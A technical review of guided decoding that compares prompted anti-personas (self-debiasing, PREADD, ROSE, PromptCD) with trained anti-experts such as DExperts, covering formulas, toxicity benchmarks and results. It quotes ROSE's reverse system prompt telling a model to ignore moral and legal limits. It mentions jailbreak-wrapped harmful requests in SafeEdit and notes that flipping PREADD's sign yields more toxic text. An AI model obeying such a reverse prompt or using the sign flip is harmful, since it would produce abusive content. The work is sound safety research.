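# Prompted anti-personas and trained anti-expert models in guided decoding: cost, strength, fluency and fidelity

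## Guided decoding and the subtraction these methods share

Guided decoding controls a language model's output by changing the probability of each possible next word at every step, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set by training). Developers mostly use it to keep unwanted content, such as insults, stereotypes or false claims, out of the text. One widely studied method computes what an unwanted character, such as a bigot or a troll, would write next, and makes those words less likely. To produce this character, a developer can prompt the same model or train a second model on text of that kind. Researchers have tried both approaches, and mixtures of the two, since about 2020.

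The field's terminology is not settled. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups training-free methods by whether they act on a model's input, its internals or its output. It reserves "guided decoding" for methods that score candidate words against an explicit objective, and classes the subtraction of an unwanted character as "contrastive decoding". In the wider sense, guided decoding is any change to next-word probabilities during generation, which includes both.

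### From logits to probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

P(token) = e^z(token) / Σ e^z

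The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is 2.72 times as likely. Subtracting one set of logits from another therefore amounts to dividing one set of probabilities by the other.

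Prompting and fine-tuning both change a model's logits. A prompt is extra text placed before the input. The model takes this text into account when it computes the logits, but its weights stay the same. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on chosen examples, which changes the weights and so shifts the logits for every input without any extra text.

Either effect can be expressed as an offset, a number added to each token's score. *PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023) defines a prompt's offset as each token's log-probability with the prompt minus its log-probability without it. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for fine-tuning, subtracting the logits of a small untuned model from those of its tuned version and adding the difference to the logits of a much larger model. When the difference came from 7-billion-parameter versions of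 Llama 2, this closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70-billion-parameter version and its official chat version, averaged over tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. An offset can therefore reproduce much of what fine-tuning does.

Once an influence is an offset, a developer can scale it or reverse its sign. Reversal is useful because asking a model to avoid something often fails. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, note that the instruction "do not mention cats" may make cats more likely to appear. Pei and colleagues found that a prompt forbidding toxic text made OPT-6.7B, an older model not trained to follow instructions, more toxic. Newer models have that training, and the problem is smaller but remains. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a system prompt (standing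 instructions that precede the user's message) confining it to one domain, such as medicine. The model refused only about 18% of ordinary questions from outside that domain.

### The subtraction

The general formula comes from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*:

softmax( z + α(z⁺ − z⁻) )

Here z is the logits of the base model, whose output the developer wants to steer. The logits z⁻ come from an anti-expert, a model fine-tuned on unwanted text, and z⁺ from an expert, a model fine-tuned on wanted text. The contrast strength α is zero or greater. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies each token's base probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α, then rescales the results to sum to one. The expert is included to cancel what the two fine-tuned models have in common. For example, if both learned from online comments, both favour that style, and subtracting z⁻ from z⁺ removes the shared preference.

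Often there is no expert. The base model can then stand in for it, so that z⁺ = z, and the formula becomes

softmax( (1+α)z − αz⁻ )

Take a model with three possible next tokens and a contrast strength of 1.

| | "thanked" | "insulted" | "walked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base logits z | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Base probabilities | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Unwanted character's logits z⁻ | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Steered logits 2z − z⁻ | 3 | 1 | 1 |
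| Steered probabilities | 79% | 11% | 11% |

"Insulted" drops from 42% to 11%. A strength of 0.5 would have left it at 23%, and a strength of 2 would have pushed it below 2%. But "walked" also drops, from 16% to 11%, even though the unwanted character was not especially likely to use it. This happens because the factor (1+α) doubles the base logits when α is 1, which widens the gaps between them, so a token that was slightly behind "thanked" falls further behind. Plain subtraction, z − z⁻, would have given 67% for "thanked", 9% for "insulted" and 24% for "walked". The expert-free formula therefore pushes away from the unwanted character and also exaggerates the base model's existing preferences.

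PREADD looks different on paper. Pei and colleagues start from the base model's log-probabilities and add a multiple of the prompt's offset, with a negative multiplier when they want to steer away from the prompt. For toxicity they set the multiplier to −1:

log P − (log P_prompted − log P) = 2 log P − log P_prompted

A log-probability is a logit minus a constant that is the same for every token at that step, and such constants don't change the softmax output. The right-hand side is therefore equivalent to 2z − z⁻, the expert-free formula with α = 1. A prompted method and a trained one can use the same arithmetic and differ only in where z⁻ comes from.

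The methods also differ in other ways in the published experiments, which complicates comparing their results. Liu and colleagues ran their expert-free version at α = 2, twice PREADD's strength. They also applied truncation first, allowing only tokens that were already plausible under the base model, so that the subtraction could not promote stray ones.

The same expression recurs in recent work with different symbols. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) writes it as (1+β)s_e − βs_a and uses α only for the truncation threshold. Dong and colleagues also prompt the steered model, so their version contrasts a wanted system prompt with an unwanted one. *PromptCD* (2026) likewise subtracts weighted log-probabilities under a negative prompt from log-probabilities under a positive one.

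### Where the unwanted logits come from

The source of z⁻ depends on two separate choices. The unwanted character can be described in a prompt that a person can read and edit, or trained by fitting parameters to a set of examples. It can also come from either the base model or another model. All four combinations exist, though people tend to assume that "prompted" means "same model" and "trained" means "separate model".

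| | In the base model | In another model |
|---|---|---|
| **Written** | Anti-persona | Prompt given to a helper model |
| **Trained** | Soft prompt | Anti-expert; most discriminators |

An anti-persona is an unwanted character that a prompt evokes in the base model itself. PREADD, the system-prompt contrasts of 2026 and ROSE all use anti-personas. ROSE, which Si and colleagues tested, penalises the tokens the model favours under a "reverse prompt" asking for bad behaviour.

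Unlike a prompted anti-persona, the anti-expert in DExperts is a separate, trained model. It has to share the base model's vocabulary because the subtraction is done token by token, but it can be much smaller than the base model.

Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022), in *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, fill the other two cells. They put a trained character in the base model by assembling a toxic prompt of about 900 tokens by hand, then training a soft prompt, a short run of vectors placed before the input, to have the same effect while the model's weights stayed frozen. They also put a written character in a separate model, using each of four sizes of GPT-2, given the written prompts, to steer each of the others. Toxicity fell most when the smallest model did the steering, whichever model was being steered. Written characters in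 separate models have had little attention since, which seems a pity given that result.

Discriminators fit the grid less neatly. A discriminator is a classifier that estimates how likely the text is to have some attribute if a candidate token is added. The method multiplies the token's base probability by that estimate. FUDGE, which Pei and colleagues compared with PREADD, trains such a classifier directly. GeDi instead uses a language model trained to write in either of two modes. According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), it compares the text's likelihood under a wanted and an unwanted control code. Both discriminators are trained and are separate from the base model. Dekoninck and colleagues show that classifiers and subtractions can both be written as weighted terms added to the base model's log-probabilities.

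The arithmetic still differs in one respect. DExperts multiplies the base probability by a power of P⁺/P⁻, while Wingate and colleagues, whose characters come from prompts, also use a classifier form that multiplies it by a power of P⁺/(P⁺ + P⁻). The classifier form can sharply lower a token's probability but can hardly raise it. Suppose the power is 1. If the unwanted character gives a token 100 times the probability that the wanted one does, both forms cut the token's probability to about a hundredth, before rescaling. If the two probabilities are swapped, the DExperts ratio multiplies the token's probability by 100, while the classifier form multiplies it by 0.99.

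### How researchers test these methods

Most of the direct comparisons take toxicity as the unwanted trait and use some version of the same test. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentences from English web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of a toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first halves are the prompts, and about 22,000 of them are themselves toxic. The model continues each prompt 25 times, by up to 20 tokens, and an automatic classifier scores each continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1.

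Average maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or higher. Both depend on the most toxic of the 25 continuations, so a mostly polite model can score badly. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-2 Large without steering on 10,000 non-toxic prompts and got an average maximum toxicity of 0.527 and a toxicity probability of 0.520.

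The classifier is nearly always Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues checked it against their own judgement and agreed with it on 88 of 100 web documents, but on only 80 of 100 texts generated by GPT-2, the kind of text that matters here.

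Perspective's scores have also changed over time. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. When other researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by a net 49%. Scores from 2021 and 2023 are therefore not on the same scale, and comparisons are reliable mainly within one paper, when everything was scored at the same time. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) reran every rival method for this reason in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, which applies the test to Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2-2B. They also drew three continuations per prompt instead of 25, which by itself lowers the maximum score. Rescoring with Perspective will no longer be possible after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement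 and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day.

Hartmann and colleagues also worry that Perspective ended up grading systems built from its own labels, such as DExperts. Liu and colleagues report instead that the DExperts anti-expert learned from about 160,000 comments that human annotators had marked as toxic, in a dataset from a Jigsaw competition. The link is less direct than Hartmann and colleagues suggest, but the anti-expert still learned toxicity from data supplied by Jigsaw, which also makes Perspective. A written prompt isn't trained on that data, and Wingate and colleagues concede that theirs may not match what Perspective scores as toxic. The test may therefore favour trained methods, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

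Papers usually measure fluency by perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under some reference model. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability that the reference model gives each token. A perplexity of 25 means that the reference model was, on average, as uncertain as in a choice among 25 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity usually counts as more fluent, but the value depends on the reference model, and papers use different ones. Sampling only from the likeliest tokens also tends to lower perplexity. In Pei and colleagues' toxicity test, FUDGE scored 22.1 and the unsteered model scored 49.9, which they attributed to FUDGE drawing only from the 100 likeliest tokens while the other methods drew from the whole vocabulary.

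The choice of a source for z⁻ depends on strength, fluency, cost and fidelity. Strength is how far the unwanted behaviour falls, and fluency is how well the text still reads. Cost includes the data and training needed beforehand and the extra computation at every token. Fidelity is how closely z⁻ matches the character the developer had in mind. The formula subtracts z⁻ even when the match is poor, which can make the unwanted behaviour more likely. If the unwanted character's logits for "thanked" and "insulted" were swapped in the example above, the same subtraction would raise the probability of "insulted" to 79%.

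## The case for prompting the same model into the unwanted character

A language model trained on web pages has learned from a great deal of abuse, so its weights already encode fairly accurately how a bigot or a troll writes. Researchers who favour anti-personas argue that developers should use this knowledge instead of training a second model. A one-sentence description then replaces a labelled dataset, and anyone who can write the sentence can decide what the model should avoid. These researchers also expect the method to improve without further effort, because a better base model should imitate the unwanted character better.

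Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, first tested whether models could recognise such text. They took sentences that GPT-2 had written, added a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?", and compared the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No". Perspective API supplied the reference answers for six attributes, including toxicity, profanity and threats. Accuracy rose with model size, from chance level for the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to 72.7% for GPT2-XL (1.5 billion) and 87.3% for the 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5. The test does not measure how well a model can write such text, which is what steering depends on.

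### Self-debiasing step by step

Schick and colleagues called their steering method self-debiasing. It places a template in front of the text so far: "The following text contains", then a description of the unwanted attribute, then a colon. For toxicity the description is "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". The model computes its next-token probabilities twice, with and without the template, and the method takes the difference for each token w:

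Δ(w) = P(w | text) − P(w | template + text)

If Δ is negative, the template has made the token more likely, and the method treats the token as unwanted. It multiplies each token's base probability by a factor and rescales the results to sum to one:

factor = 1, if Δ ≥ 0

factor = e^(λΔ), but never below 0.01, if Δ < 0

The constant λ sets how severe the penalty is. The floor of 0.01 keeps perplexity finite. Without it, some factors were so small that the computer rounded the resulting probability to zero, and perplexity is infinite if any token in the evaluated text has probability zero.

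To steer against several attributes at once, the method runs the model with a separate template for each and uses the smallest resulting Δ. A token therefore loses probability if any one template makes it more likely.

Here is the three-token example from the previous section, with λ = 10.

| | "thanked" | "insulted" | "walked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Probability with the template | 11% | 79% | 11% |
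| Δ | +0.32 | −0.36 | +0.05 |
| Factor | 1 | 0.026 | 1 |
| Steered probability | 72% | 2% | 26% |

Self-debiasing leaves "thanked" 2.72 times as likely as "walked", the same ratio as before steering, because both words have a factor of 1 and rescaling raises their probabilities in proportion. The expert-free formula, 2z − z⁻, raised that ratio to 7.39 and made "walked" less likely than before, although it was not an unwanted word. Schick and colleagues considered it the most important advantage of their method that it does not distort the probabilities of acceptable words in this way. This also means that self-debiasing cannot promote a stray token over a sensible one, which is the problem truncation is meant to solve.

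Because the penalty depends on differences in probability, it barely affects rare words. Suppose the template raises a slur from 0.1% to 1%. Then Δ is −0.009, and at λ = 10 the slur keeps 91% of its probability before rescaling. The logit formula with α = 1 would have cut it to a tenth. The penalty is also limited for words that the base model already rates as very likely. If a token has a probability of 95%, the template can add at most five points, so at λ = 10 the factor cannot fall below 0.61. This may explain one of the failures that Schick and colleagues printed, in which GPT2-XL continued a prompt with exactly the same repeated death threat with or without steering.

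### What it achieved on GPT-2

The main test used 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that lead many models to produce toxic text. GPT2-XL generated a 20-token continuation of each prompt, with self-debiasing applied against all six attributes at once. Perspective API then classified each continuation as having or lacking each attribute.

| | Continuations with an unwanted attribute (average of six) | Perplexity |
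|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, unsteered | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| Self-debiasing with keywords only, λ = 100 | 22.3% | 19.5 |
| List of 403 banned words | 27.2% | not measured |
| Further training on 10,000 clean documents | 32.8% | 18.8 |

The perplexity figures in this table measure how well the steered model predicted Wikipedia articles, so they show damage to ordinary prediction but are weak evidence of how the continuations read. To assess the continuations themselves, Schick and colleagues had crowdworkers rate those for 100 of the prompts at λ = 100. The average share with an unwanted attribute fell from 25.2% to 12.7%, and the share rated fluent rose slightly, from 83.3% to 87.0%. Perspective had flagged nearly twice as many of these continuations as the crowdworkers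 did, but the relative drop was similar.

The last row of the table matters most for the argument about data, because fine-tuning on 10,000 non-toxic documents reduced toxicity less than a one-sentence description did. Fine-tuning is a weak baseline, though, since it only showed the model good text and didn't subtract any toxic behavior. The two approaches can also be combined. Self-debiasing at λ = 10 lowered the fine-tuned model's toxicity from 32.8% to 25.0%.

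The description can cover unwanted traits other than toxicity. Schick and colleagues tried a template about discrimination on CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences in which one is more stereotyped than the other. RoBERTa-large, a model that fills in missing words, rated the more stereotyped sentence as more likely in 65.5% of pairs before steering and 58.8% after, where 50% would be ideal. The result got worse for sexual orientation, both in this model and in the two others they tested. In one such pair, one sentence says that gay men can't be trusted and the other says the same of straight men. Both sentences discriminate, so a template about discrimination cannot separate them.

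### Why evoke the bad text instead of forbidding it

Schick and colleagues had two objections to the simpler method of putting "The following text does not contain a threat" before the input and letting the model write. The first was that language models of the time often misread negation. The second applies even when a model understands the negation. A text introduced with "The following text is not racist" is probably about race, or could at least pass for racist, because people have no reason to say this about an unrelated text. A model that has learned how people write will therefore move towards the subject. The instruction then changes the probability of every word, including harmless ones. Subtraction avoids this because the model writes from the plain text and the template only identifies the words to penalise.

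Pei and colleagues tested both kinds of prompt with nearly the same wording. On their most toxic prompts, OPT-6.7B had an average toxicity of 0.375 without steering and 0.441 with a prefix saying that the text was not threatening, explicit or profane. A similar prefix about gender stereotypes also increased gender bias. On GPT-J-6B, the toxicity prefix again raised toxicity, but the gender prefix slightly reduced bias, so a negated prefix does not always increase the trait it negates.

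Recent work is similarly mixed. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) examines nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, and describes two opposing effects. To follow "do not mention X", a model has to represent X internally, which can make X more likely. But some attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of the text, lower the probability of forbidden words. The strength of the rebound toward X depends on the model's family and size. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers "Paris" when told to name the capital of France without using that word. It finds that a ban lowers the word's probability when it succeeds, but much less or not at all when it fails. Failing to understand negation therefore doesn't fully explain the errors, because a ban can lower the word's probability and still be too weak to prevent the obvious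 answer.

### PREADD and freely adjustable strength

Like self-debiasing, PREADD prompts the model for the unwanted text, but it works with the offset that the prompt causes in each token's log-probability. For toxicity, Pei and colleagues put a sentence before the input saying that the text contains stereotypes, threats, sexual content or swearing. Multiplying the offset by 1 gives ordinary prompting, multiplying by 2 exaggerates the prompt's effect, and multiplying by −1 steers away from it. PREADD can therefore strengthen or suppress an attribute by changing one number, whereas self-debiasing can only suppress it.

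Because the offset is relative, PREADD penalises rare slurs as heavily as common ones. It also rewards tokens that the prefix makes less likely, some of which are nonsense. Pei and colleagues found that the text tended to degenerate when the multiplier went beyond about 2.5 in either direction. They sampled from the whole vocabulary and suggested truncation as a remedy.

One variant of PREADD replaced the written description with a real example, using whichever of the 1,000 most toxic sentences outside the test set was most similar to the input. Compared with the written description, this gave slightly lower average toxicity on random prompts (0.122 against 0.134) but higher toxicity on the most toxic prompts (0.326 against 0.299). These results are good evidence that a plain description is enough, at least for something as familiar as toxicity.

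Prompting needs no training data, which matters more when the attribute is subtle. For gender bias, Pei and colleagues measured how far the probability of a female pronoun was from 50%, averaged over 40 occupations. Steering the model away from its predictions under the prefix "The following text exhibits gender stereotypes" reduced this distance from 0.201 to 0.157, while a discriminator trained on only 792 examples left it unchanged.

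### Reverse system prompts on chat models

GPT-2 and OPT only continue text. Chat models take instructions, so a developer can order them to misbehave. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, gave each model two system prompts. The positive one was the standard prompt for Llama 2, which asks for helpful, respectful, honest and safe answers. The reverse prompt told the model that it was a "flattering, unhelpful, disrespectful, and dishonest AI Assistant" which must answer every question and ignore moral and legal limits. At each step the model processes the question and the answer so far under both prompts. ROSE then computes

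z⁺ − c·z⁻

where z⁺ are the logits under the positive prompt, z⁻ those under the reverse prompt, and c a weight. It picks the token with the highest score, adds it to both versions of the text and repeats.

The weight c can be converted into the contrast strength α. Dividing every score by 1 − c leaves the highest-scoring token the same and gives (1+α)z⁺ − αz⁻, with α = c/(1 − c). Zhong and colleagues used c = 0.5 for open questions, which corresponds to α = 1, and 0.7 for multiple choice, which corresponds to about 2.3. Their results got worse when c reached 1.1. This may be because any preference the two prompts share cancels out at c = 1 and counts against a token when c is higher, so the method begins to penalise ordinary good English.

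On CValues, a Chinese test of responsible judgement with 1,712 multiple-choice questions, every model improved, though by very different amounts.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | ROSE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-Alpaca-7B | 80.37 | 84.22 | +3.85 |
| Alpaca-7B | 68.81 | 72.49 | +3.68 |
| Vicuna-7B | 64.89 | 67.82 | +2.93 |
| InternLM-chat-7B | 85.28 | 85.92 | +0.64 |
| Qwen-chat-7B | 89.19 | 89.25 | +0.06 |

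The top three models had been trained only to follow instructions. InternLM-chat and Qwen-chat had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers people prefer. Qwen-chat's gain amounts to one question out of 1,712. It could still have improved by nearly 11 points, so a high starting score can't fully explain the small gain. RLHF can't fully explain it either, since Llama 2's chat version had also gone through RLHF and gained 3.74 points.

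Open questions showed larger effects. On HarmfulQA, a set of 1,960 harmful requests, ROSE raised Alpaca-13B's safety score from 60.3 to 74.3, with ChatGPT judging the responses. On CValues, Alpaca-7B with ROSE scored 72.49, almost the same as the 72.55 of a version with additional safety training, which is strong support for skipping that training. Alpaca-7B also became more useful on everyday instructions. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.3% to 43.2%, perhaps because the reverse prompt describes an unhelpful assistant as well as an unsafe one.

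Another of Zhong and colleagues' results weakens the argument about negation. The positive prompt contains many prohibitions, such as those against harmful, racist or illegal content. On DangerousQA, another set of harmful requests, adding this prompt raised Alpaca-7B's safety score from 25 to 69, and ROSE then added 7.5 points. For a model that can follow instructions, forbidding bad behaviour produced most of the improvement, and subtracting the anti-persona was a useful supplement. The case for evoking the bad text is much stronger for models without instruction training, the kind for which Schick, Pei and their colleagues made it.

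### The methods of 2026

*PromptCD* starts from the observation that a good prompt often moves the model most of the way to the wanted answer, but not far enough to change the output. In one example, Llama-2-7B-chat had to answer from a text claiming that the official language of France is English. Without the text, the logits were 19.3 for "French" and 12.2 for "English". With the text and a prompt to rely on it, they were 17.6 and 17.1, so the model still answered "French". If a negative prompt telling the model to answer from memory brought back the original logits, subtracting half of them from the prompted logits would leave "French" at 7.9 and "English" at 11.0, and the answer would change.

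PromptCD's score is the log-probability under the positive prompt minus half the log-probability under the negative one, so it ranks tokens as the general formula does at α = 1. Unlike ROSE, PromptCD applies truncation, keeping only tokens whose probability under the positive prompt is at least a set fraction of the top token's. In a question-answering test, Llama-2-7B gave one of the two expected answers 77.8% of the time with truncation and 30.7% without it.

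Its harmlessness test, SafeEdit, contains 1,350 harmful requests embedded in jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model drop its safeguards. The table shows the share of safe responses and a fluency score based on short word sequences. A higher fluency score is better.

| Model | Safe responses, unsteered | Safe responses, PromptCD | Fluency, unsteered | Fluency, PromptCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
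| Llama-2-7B-chat | 40.6% | 96.7% | 7.01 | 7.29 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.2% | 95.3% | 7.46 | 5.95 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 9.9% | 38.7% | 7.66 | 7.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 76.0% | 8.01 | 6.44 |

These gains are much larger than ROSE's, but they are measured against the original model, and PromptCD adds a positive prompt as well as a subtraction, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes. The test of answering from a given text includes results for prompts alone, and the subtraction sometimes added little to them. On one dataset, the best prompt alone raised Llama-2-7B-chat's share of answers that followed the text from 43% to 75%, and PromptCD reached 76%. For Mistral, the figures were 46%, 73% and 86%. The same method also improved honesty when given a different pair of prompts. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct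 rose from 32% to 49%.

Dong and colleagues subtract something that few people would call a villain. Their method, system prompt strength, computes

z_s + α(z_s − z_d)

where z_s are the logits under the developer's own system prompt and z_d those under a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". The anti-persona here is the helpful assistant itself. A developer who wants a model to play a struggling pupil, or to refuse questions outside its field, is working against the habits that chat training instilled. At α = 0 the system prompt acts as usual, and higher values exaggerate whatever distinguishes it from the default.

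The experiments used three sizes of Qwen-2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3.1-32B. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact instructions about format and length, amplification at α = 1 raised strict accuracy by 1.1 to 8.5 points. At α = 2, four of the five models did worse than with no amplification. The effect was far larger when the requested character clashed with the model's training. Qwen-2.5-14B, asked to answer mathematics questions as a weak student, still got 91% right under ordinary prompting, but only 31.5% at α = 1 and 11% at α = 2. Amplification also hurt the same model when it played a strong student, lowering its accuracy from 92.5% to 75.5% at α = 2.

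The off-topic test shows the benefit of describing the unwanted character precisely. Llama-3.1-8B originally refused 18% of questions from outside its assigned field. When Dong and colleagues subtracted the default assistant at α = 1, it refused 61%, but its acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 99% to 73%. They then replaced the default with a description of the actual fault, "an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of your role". At α = 3, the model refused 63% of off-topic questions and still accepted 96% of legitimate ones. The more precise anti-persona thus gave the same benefit with very little of the harm. However, it worked less well on disguised off-topic questions, of which the model refused only 5%, compared with 15% when the default was subtracted.

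### Does a better base model give a better contrast?

Pei and colleagues argue that prompting may improve along with the base model, while a separately trained helper need not. This is plausible, and it fits the rise in self-diagnosis with model size, but the steering results support it less well. Dong and colleagues tested how far a single statement shifts a model's persona, and setting α = 1 raised the score by 0.11 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, 0.07 for the 14-billion and 0.04 for the 32-billion. The largest model still scored highest, but it needed the contrast least. ROSE's gains on CValues were also smallest for the two models that scored highest without it. Wingate and colleagues found that the smallest GPT-2 was the best at steering the others, which is the opposite of what Pei and colleagues' argument implies.

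However, ROSE improved Alpaca-13B more than Alpaca-7B on both DangerousQA and HarmfulQA. Together, the results suggest that better models produce better steered text, but that subtraction tends to add less as the model learns to follow its prompt. None of these tests used a model above 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

### Does the wording matter?

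The method relies on a one-sentence prompt, but small changes to the wording probably don't matter much. Zhong and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rewrite their reverse prompt in eight ways and ran each version on Vicuna-7B. All eight beat ordinary decoding on CValues, with scores in a narrow range. But eight paraphrases of one successful prompt are a weaker test than prompts written independently by eight people. Stability under rewording also doesn't prove that the model is using the description, since even a prompt of random words gave Alpaca-7B most of the gain.

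The subtraction can make up for a mediocre system prompt. Dong and colleagues wrote the wanted system prompt in five styles for Qwen-2.5-7B. Under ordinary prompting, strict accuracy on IFEval ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% across the styles. With the subtraction at α = 1, it ranged from 65.0% to 68.6%, and the style that had scored lowest gained the most.

Larger changes in wording do affect the results. When Schick and colleagues replaced their descriptions with bare keywords such as "rude" and "sexist", the average share of continuations with an unwanted attribute was 22.3%, compared with 17.6% for full descriptions at the same λ. Pei and colleagues also warn that the best results may take some manual work on the prompt. But trying another sentence takes minutes, and the developer can read it to see what behavior it describes.

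### Who sets the policy

If a sentence defines the unwanted character, people outside the company that trained the model can write it. Schick and colleagues give the example of a crime novelist, who may want to keep violence in the text but remove racism. With self-debiasing, the novelist can prompt the model with a description of racism and leave out the one for violence. Schick and colleagues also hoped that fact-checkers and anti-hate groups would write descriptions for the communities they know, instead of relying on a social media company's definition of toxicity. This was partly a criticism of their own experiments, which took their descriptions from Perspective API.

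*STEER-Away* (Trache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, takes a step in this direction. It infers which kinds of toxic language bother a particular user, then steers Llama 3.1 8B with a contrast chosen to match, without any training. The better of its two methods brought the output 12.65% closer to the user's profile on average and lost less than 1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The thesis used automatic scores both to define the profiles and to measure success, and no users judged the results.

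In practice, the user needs access to the model's logits at every step, which means either running an open model or using a provider that has built the setting into its service. Either way, every token requires a second pass through the model. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that PREADD can also be used to write more toxic text by changing the sign, and a user who can write the description can also choose the sign.

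## The case for training a separate anti-expert

Researchers who favour anti-experts argue that a model learns more from examples of toxic text than from a description such as "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language", because abusive writers have habits that nobody would think to describe. The DExperts paper, by Liu and colleagues, opens with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". In its illustration, a model trained on toxic comments gives more weight to "her" as the next word than to "his". Neither word is offensive, so a list of banned words would miss the difference, and a one-sentence description might miss it too. Subtracting the toxic model's logits makes "her" less likely, which also makes the sentence less likely to end in an assault. The example is invented, so it is not evidence for the argument.

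A small anti-expert may be able to steer a large model, because it doesn't write the text itself and only has to indicate which words the unwanted character uses more than other writers do. A developer with labelled examples can also train an expert on the acceptable ones, so that what the two models share cancels out. Prompted methods such as ROSE and PromptCD can do this too, by pairing a positive prompt with a negative one, but an expert and anti-expert trained on labelled text from a single source should match each other more closely.

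### DExperts step by step

Liu and colleagues took comments from the Jigsaw competition and counted as toxic those that at least half of the annotators had marked as such, and as non-toxic those that none had. Leaving out the rest gave them 159,782 toxic comments and about 1.4 million non-toxic ones. They then fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on each set at each of three sizes, Small (124 million parameters), Medium (355 million) and Large (774 million). Each copy learns to continue text in the manner of the comments it was trained on, not to classify comments as toxic or non-toxic.

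The base model is GPT-2 Large. Each new token takes three steps:

1. The base model, the expert and the anti-expert each process the prompt and the text so far, and compute the logits z, z⁺ and z⁻.
2. The program keeps the base model's likeliest tokens, just enough of them to cover 90% of the probability, and rules out all others.
3. It adds α(z⁺ − z⁻) to the base logits of the remaining tokens, with α = 2, and draws the next token from the result.

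Truncation has to come before the subtraction. Suppose the base model and the expert both give a nonsensical token a probability of one in a million, and the anti-expert gives it one in a billion. The ratio P⁺/P⁻ is then 1,000, and at α = 2 the formula multiplies the token's probability by 1,000², or a million. The token would become one of the likeliest, even though all three models give it a tiny probability, because the anti-expert's is the lowest. Truncating first removes such tokens. The drawback is that the method can only choose among tokens that are already plausible under the base model, so if all of these are hostile, the output will be too.

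### What the "non-toxic" expert is for

Liu and colleagues used the expert to model the same kind of comment as the anti-expert, and they doubted that any language model could be truly free of social bias. When the non-toxic expert wrote the continuations by itself, average maximum toxicity fell only from 0.527 to 0.485, but it fell to 0.314 when the expert and anti-expert together steered GPT-2. The expert is therefore not much less toxic than the model it helps to steer, and it is useful mostly for its contrast with the anti-expert.

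In an invented example with a contrast strength of 1, both fine-tuned models often write "lol" because they have learned from online comments, but only the anti-expert often writes "idiot".

| | "said" | "lol" | "idiot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base logits z | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Anti-expert's logits z⁻ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Expert's logits z⁺ | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Base probabilities | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Steered with the anti-expert alone | 96% | 2% | 2% |
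| Steered with the pair | 72% | 27% | 1% |

The expert shares the anti-expert's preference for "lol", so that preference cancels out and only "idiot" loses probability. Without the expert, the method penalises both words equally, because it can't separate how toxic commenters write from how commenters write in general. The cancellation depends on a good match between the two datasets. An expert trained on news articles would leave the difference between news and online comments in the offset, and the steered model would drift towards newspaper prose.

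Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular material, offers a way to do without the expert. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, train a single assistant model to reproduce the unwanted documents and to give every token the same probability on other text, where subtracting its equal logits changes nothing. If the unwanted document is a biography of Isaac Newton, the assistant strongly predicts "physicist" after "Isaac Newton was a famous", so the subtraction suppresses that answer. After "Aristotle was a famous", the assistant's predictions are flat, so the original model answers as before. On TOFU, a test of forgetting facts about fictional writers, the model lost none of its general usefulness with this method, but lost 17% on average with rival methods that forgot about as well.

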